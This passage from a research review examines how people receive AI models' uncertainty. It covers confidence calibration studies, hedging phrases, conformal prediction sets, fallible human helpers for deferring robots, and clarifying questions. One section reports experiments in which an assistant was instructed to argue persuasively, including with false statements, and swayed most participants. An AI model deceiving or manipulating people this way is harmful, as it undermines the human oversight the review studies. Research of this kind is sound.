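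The larger model may not be the better one. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that Qwen3-80B completed 63% of tasks in a version of MiniGrid where the agent sees only part of the grid, while Qwen3-480B completed 21.5% and GPT-5.2 completed 86.5%. An agent that deferred from Qwen3-80B to Qwen3-480B would probably have completed fewer tasks the more often it deferred, however good its confidence signal was.

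### Evidence from deployed agents

These experiments all use benchmarks, simulations or replays of recorded runs, and none shows whether deferral reduced errors or costs for an agent in everyday use. Lin and colleagues describe a study of safety-critical deployments in which several failures were due more to outdated data, unclear handovers to people and delays between components than to model errors. A confidence signal that covers only the model's output would miss such problems.

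## Experiments with people who receive the model's uncertainty

A deferred case often goes to a person, and most of the calculations so far assume that this person decides correctly, which experiments give reasons to doubt. People respond strongly when a model expresses doubt, but they are poor at spotting wrong answers when it doesn't. They also keep following a bad assistant unless someone shows them the right answers, and answering a system's questions can make them less careful afterwards.

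### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with participants' confidence in the same answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence, which participants never saw, by the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer or, for trivia, by P(True).

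The table shows how well each kind of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones when the models explained themselves in their default style.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher than the models'. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the readers' ECE was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' ECE was high mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

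The choice of questions probably widened this calibration gap. The researchers picked questions spread fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expects an assistant to be right most of the time would look less overconfident on an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions.

In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in GPT-3.5's answers without making them better at telling which were correct. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but readers' AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

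The same experiment varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The wording was assigned without regard to the model's real confidence. To simulate a system whose wording reflects its confidence, the analysis kept only the ratings where the two matched. Both gaps narrowed, although readers generally remained worse calibrated than the models. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for two models and moderate for PaLM 2. Some improvement was to be expected, because readers who take such wording at face value get some of the information in the model's confidence. People using a working system could also learn over time how far to trust the wording, which they had no chance to do in this experiment.

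Matched wording did not lead to more right answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so even when they rightly doubted the model's answer, they had no better answer to give. Telling people about uncertainty improves decisions only if they have another way to find the right answer, such as their own knowledge, a search or a colleague.

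GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this work to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are newer but also well behind current models. Across languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's answers with strongly confident wording were wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it did not, and the Llama models showed no significant difference. Readers therefore had little to gain from considering how confident the models sounded by default.

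### Phrases that express doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The task was a simulated trivia game, and the answers did not come from a real model.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
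| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the drop from phrases without "not sure" to phrases with it is much too large to be chance. Nearly everyone rejected the answer when the phrase expressed doubt, while two thirds relied on it when the phrase was neutral, such as "I would answer".

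Wording of this kind mostly sorts answers into two groups, doubtful and not doubtful. A person who considers an error twice as bad as a deferral should accept answers at 50% confidence, and one who considers it ten times as bad should wait for 90% (see the section on decision theory). If the model writes "I'm not sure" whenever its confidence is below 70%, both will probably reject the same answers, so the developer who chose 70% has in effect decided for them. A calibrated number would let each person apply their own threshold, if they understand the number.

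Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. Expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance (fewer people accepted wrong answers) and made participants' own answers more accurate. First-person phrases, like the one in the title, were particularly effective. Steyvers and colleagues, who used different questions and a different procedure, found no gain in accuracy. One possible explanation for the difference is that people who doubted a medical answer were better able to reach the right one.

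Doubtful wording helps only to the extent that a model uses it more often for wrong answers than for right ones. If it were equally common in both, people would discard the same proportion of each.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People might also learn from experience which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others received no feedback.

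The table gives the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure about this question, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third, they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Fifth question and feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
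|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. The 10-point difference in the last row is not statistically significant. With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, though 61% still followed it when they were unsure.

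Feedback also has a drawback, because a visible record of success makes an error more persuasive. Among people who could see that the assistant had been right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been confident in when the assistant gave a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The same could happen to someone who supervises a generally reliable agent, so even an agent with a good record needs to signal doubt about individual cases.

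Participants without feedback were somewhat aware of the problem. In the second experiment, when asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. They also resisted false claims more often than true ones on the early questions, which they felt sure about. But this awareness did not carry over to the fifth question, about which they knew little.

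These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false statements, and nearly all the participants in these three experiments were psychology students. A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and a broader group of people, all of whom received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded them in 83% of discussions, compared with 65% for human advisers given the same task. It was just as persuasive in the first disagreement, before it had a track record. People therefore started with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of errors.

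None of the assistants gave a calibrated confidence figure, so the experiments don't test whether one would have protected people. They do show that a person reviewing an agent's proposals is unlikely to work out how reliable the agent is without outside information. When real outcomes arrive late, an operator could mix in some cases with known answers and show the reviewer the results.

### Prediction sets as advice

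A system can also show its uncertainty by giving people a set of options. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a sentence. They received no help, a list of the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal prediction set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to the same coverage as the three-label lists.

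| Task | Average size of conformal sets | p-value, conformal sets better than three labels | Model's top answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.01 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.02 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.0008 | 91.1% |

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels or no help. The effects relative to three labels were of medium size. On emotions, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only at classifying names.

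The comparison with three-label lists holds coverage fixed, so the benefit cannot come from including the right answer more often. It could come from conformal sets being smaller on average, which leaves fewer wrong options to consider, or from set size showing people how uncertain the model is. Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the trial cannot separate them.

Participants given a list of three labels also could not tell which one the model ranked first, because the researchers withheld the order and the probabilities. Those given conformal sets could tell whenever the set had a single label. No group saw the model's top answer alone or with a calibrated probability, so the trial does not show that a set is better than a single answer with a confidence figure. On emotions and names, the top answer was right more often than people were with any form of help. Someone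 who always copied it would have scored about 67% on emotions, 8 points more than the average participant with conformal sets.

A follow-up test suggests that single-label sets help people most. It repeated the emotion task with larger sets, averaging 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of the same size in both versions, but the version with larger sets had fewer single-label ones. In all three tasks, conformal sets helped most, compared with the other conditions, when they contained a single label.

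In KnowNo, the robot acts alone on exactly those cases, so they never reach a person. The trial therefore provides the least support for showing people the sets that would make the robot ask for help. People who worked without help were also less accurate on the cases with larger sets, so cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. A system that defers its least certain cases may send people many cases that they can't solve either.

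Hullman and colleagues explain that larger sets are difficult to use because they don't show how likely each option is, so two sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same set. Suppose two doctors know that condition A accounts for half of all cases, B for a third and C for a sixth, and a set with 95% coverage contains B and C. The first doctor still considers B twice as likely as C and divides the 95% accordingly, which gives B 63% and C 32%. The second considers the listed conditions equally likely, at 50% each. If treatment for B is worthwhile when B is at least 60% likely, the first doctor treats the patient and the second orders more tests.

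People use sets in other ways too. In a study of image labelling that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others started from the set and considered only its labels. Some may have chosen labels outside the set because they resembled ones inside it. The trial shows that people can benefit from sets on average even if they don't use them optimally.

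Coverage figures can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues warn that people may take 95% coverage as the chance that a particular set contains the right answer, much as researchers misread 95% confidence intervals. Suppose 80% of sets have one option and are right 99% of the time, while the other 20% have several options and contain the right one 79% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%. But if the system defers to a person only when a set has several options, 21% of the sets that person sees will lack the right answer.

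Participants in the trial who saw conformal sets knew the coverage rate and chose an answer from the set about as often as that rate. They did so 95% of the time for objects (stated coverage 94%), 92% for emotions (92%) and 99% for names (98%). Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets helps people see when to trust them. However, these averages don't show that people chose answers outside the set when it lacked the correct one. Participants also saw the correct answer after every response, feedback that many real tasks lack.

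These difficulties matter less when the question is about the person's own wishes, such as which of two bowls they want. Hullman and colleagues call a person's knowledge of their own wishes a private signal and point out that even a calibrated model can't take it into account. A set suits these questions better than questions of fact.

### What a fallible helper does to a robot's guarantee

With a perfect helper and an 85% target, KnowNo's plans fail in at most 15% of tasks. In the kitchen experiment, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks. Suppose the helper gives one wrong answer in ten, independently of whether the set contains the right option, and the robot asks at most once per task. Wrong answers then affect 0.67 × 0.10 = 6.7% of tasks, so the success that the developer can count on falls to

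85% − 6.7% = 78.3%.

The true figure may be slightly higher, because some wrong answers may occur on tasks that would have failed anyway. If every set that misses the right option triggered a question, the overlap would be 15% × 0.10 = 1.5 points, and success would be 79.8%. If every such set contained a single option, there would be no overlap and success would be 78.3%.

The help rate now affects success as well as convenience. The table repeats the calculation for four help rates. Two are KnowNo's rates in the kitchen, 67% with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and the other two are for comparison.

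| Tasks with help | Assured success, perfect helper | Assured success, helper wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 84.0% |
| 67% | 85% | 78.3% |
| 86% | 85% | 76.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 75.0% |

A robot with a poor confidence signal asks its helper more questions. That is the only effect if the helper is always right, but a fallible helper may answer some of the extra questions wrongly, so the robot also completes fewer tasks. Conformal calibration therefore makes up for a poor signal only to the extent that the helper is reliable.

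A stricter target can restore the lost success, but it also adds options to the sets, which raises the help rate. If the help rate stayed at 67%, a target of 91.7% would be enough to ensure 85% success. Each extra point of coverage raises success only if it adds fewer than 10 points to the help rate. A robot that asked about every task would need a target of 95% to ensure 85%, and its success could not exceed the helper's 90%.

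Plans that depend on several answers are more likely to fail. If a task requires three answers and each is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

Independence is also an optimistic assumption. If people and models find the same cases hard, as in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the helper will be wrong more often on deferred tasks than on average. An error rate of 20% on those tasks would reduce assured success to 71.6%. A developer should measure the helper's error rate on the cases that the system defers.

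If a set leaves out the right option, a distracted person may also turn a harmless failure into a wrong action by picking something from the list instead of stopping the robot. The object task in the trial gives some evidence of this. The right label was missing from 5% of the three-label lists, but people chose a label outside the list only 3% of the time, so they must have picked a wrong label from the list in at least about 2% of cases.

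### The burden of being asked

The threshold rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a question, mainly for the person's time. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a less obvious drawback, found in a November 2026 experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three responses each participant received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week delivery time.

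| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted responses with a violation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

After answering questions, people spent a third less time on the response. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for flawed ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept a response but not noticeably better at telling good ones from bad. People felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect on behaviour.

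In the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of responses when the violation concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They named the violation in 23% of cases when the assistant had asked about the topic, compared with 37% when it had not. One question about a topic apparently made people think the assistant had dealt with it properly.

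Part of the effect may come from the responses themselves. After a question, the response followed the participant's preference, but without a question the program picked one of two options at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. This could explain much of the rise in acceptance for correct responses. It explains less convincingly why people named fewer violations on the topics they had discussed, since both options involved the same kind of violation.

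If the effect is real, the harm from asking questions should include errors that people later overlook. Suppose 10% of responses contain an error, and an overlooked error is 20 times as bad as the interruption from a round of questions. With the 13-point increase, the expected harm from additional overlooked errors is 0.10 × 0.13 × 20 = 0.26, or about a quarter of the harm from the interruption itself. The questions may still be worthwhile, because they resolve ambiguities that the model can't resolve alone, but designers should not rely on people to check the model's work more carefully afterwards.

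Fatigue could add to this. The review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have limited time and attention, and may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process. A household robot that did 30 tasks a day at KnowNo's 67% help rate would ask about 20 questions daily. Participants in the clarifying-question study reviewed three responses, and those in the prediction-set trial and its follow-ups gave about 70 answers each. These sessions are too short to show how carefully people would answer after weeks of such questions, or how often they would approve without checking.

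In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's responses and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants in quiz, summary and travel-planning tasks. People who let more errors into their work tended to skip the task description and copy whole passages. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the statement anyway. These findings are correlational, but the last one suggests that a warning may fail even when it makes people doubt an answer, if they check it only with the model that gave it.
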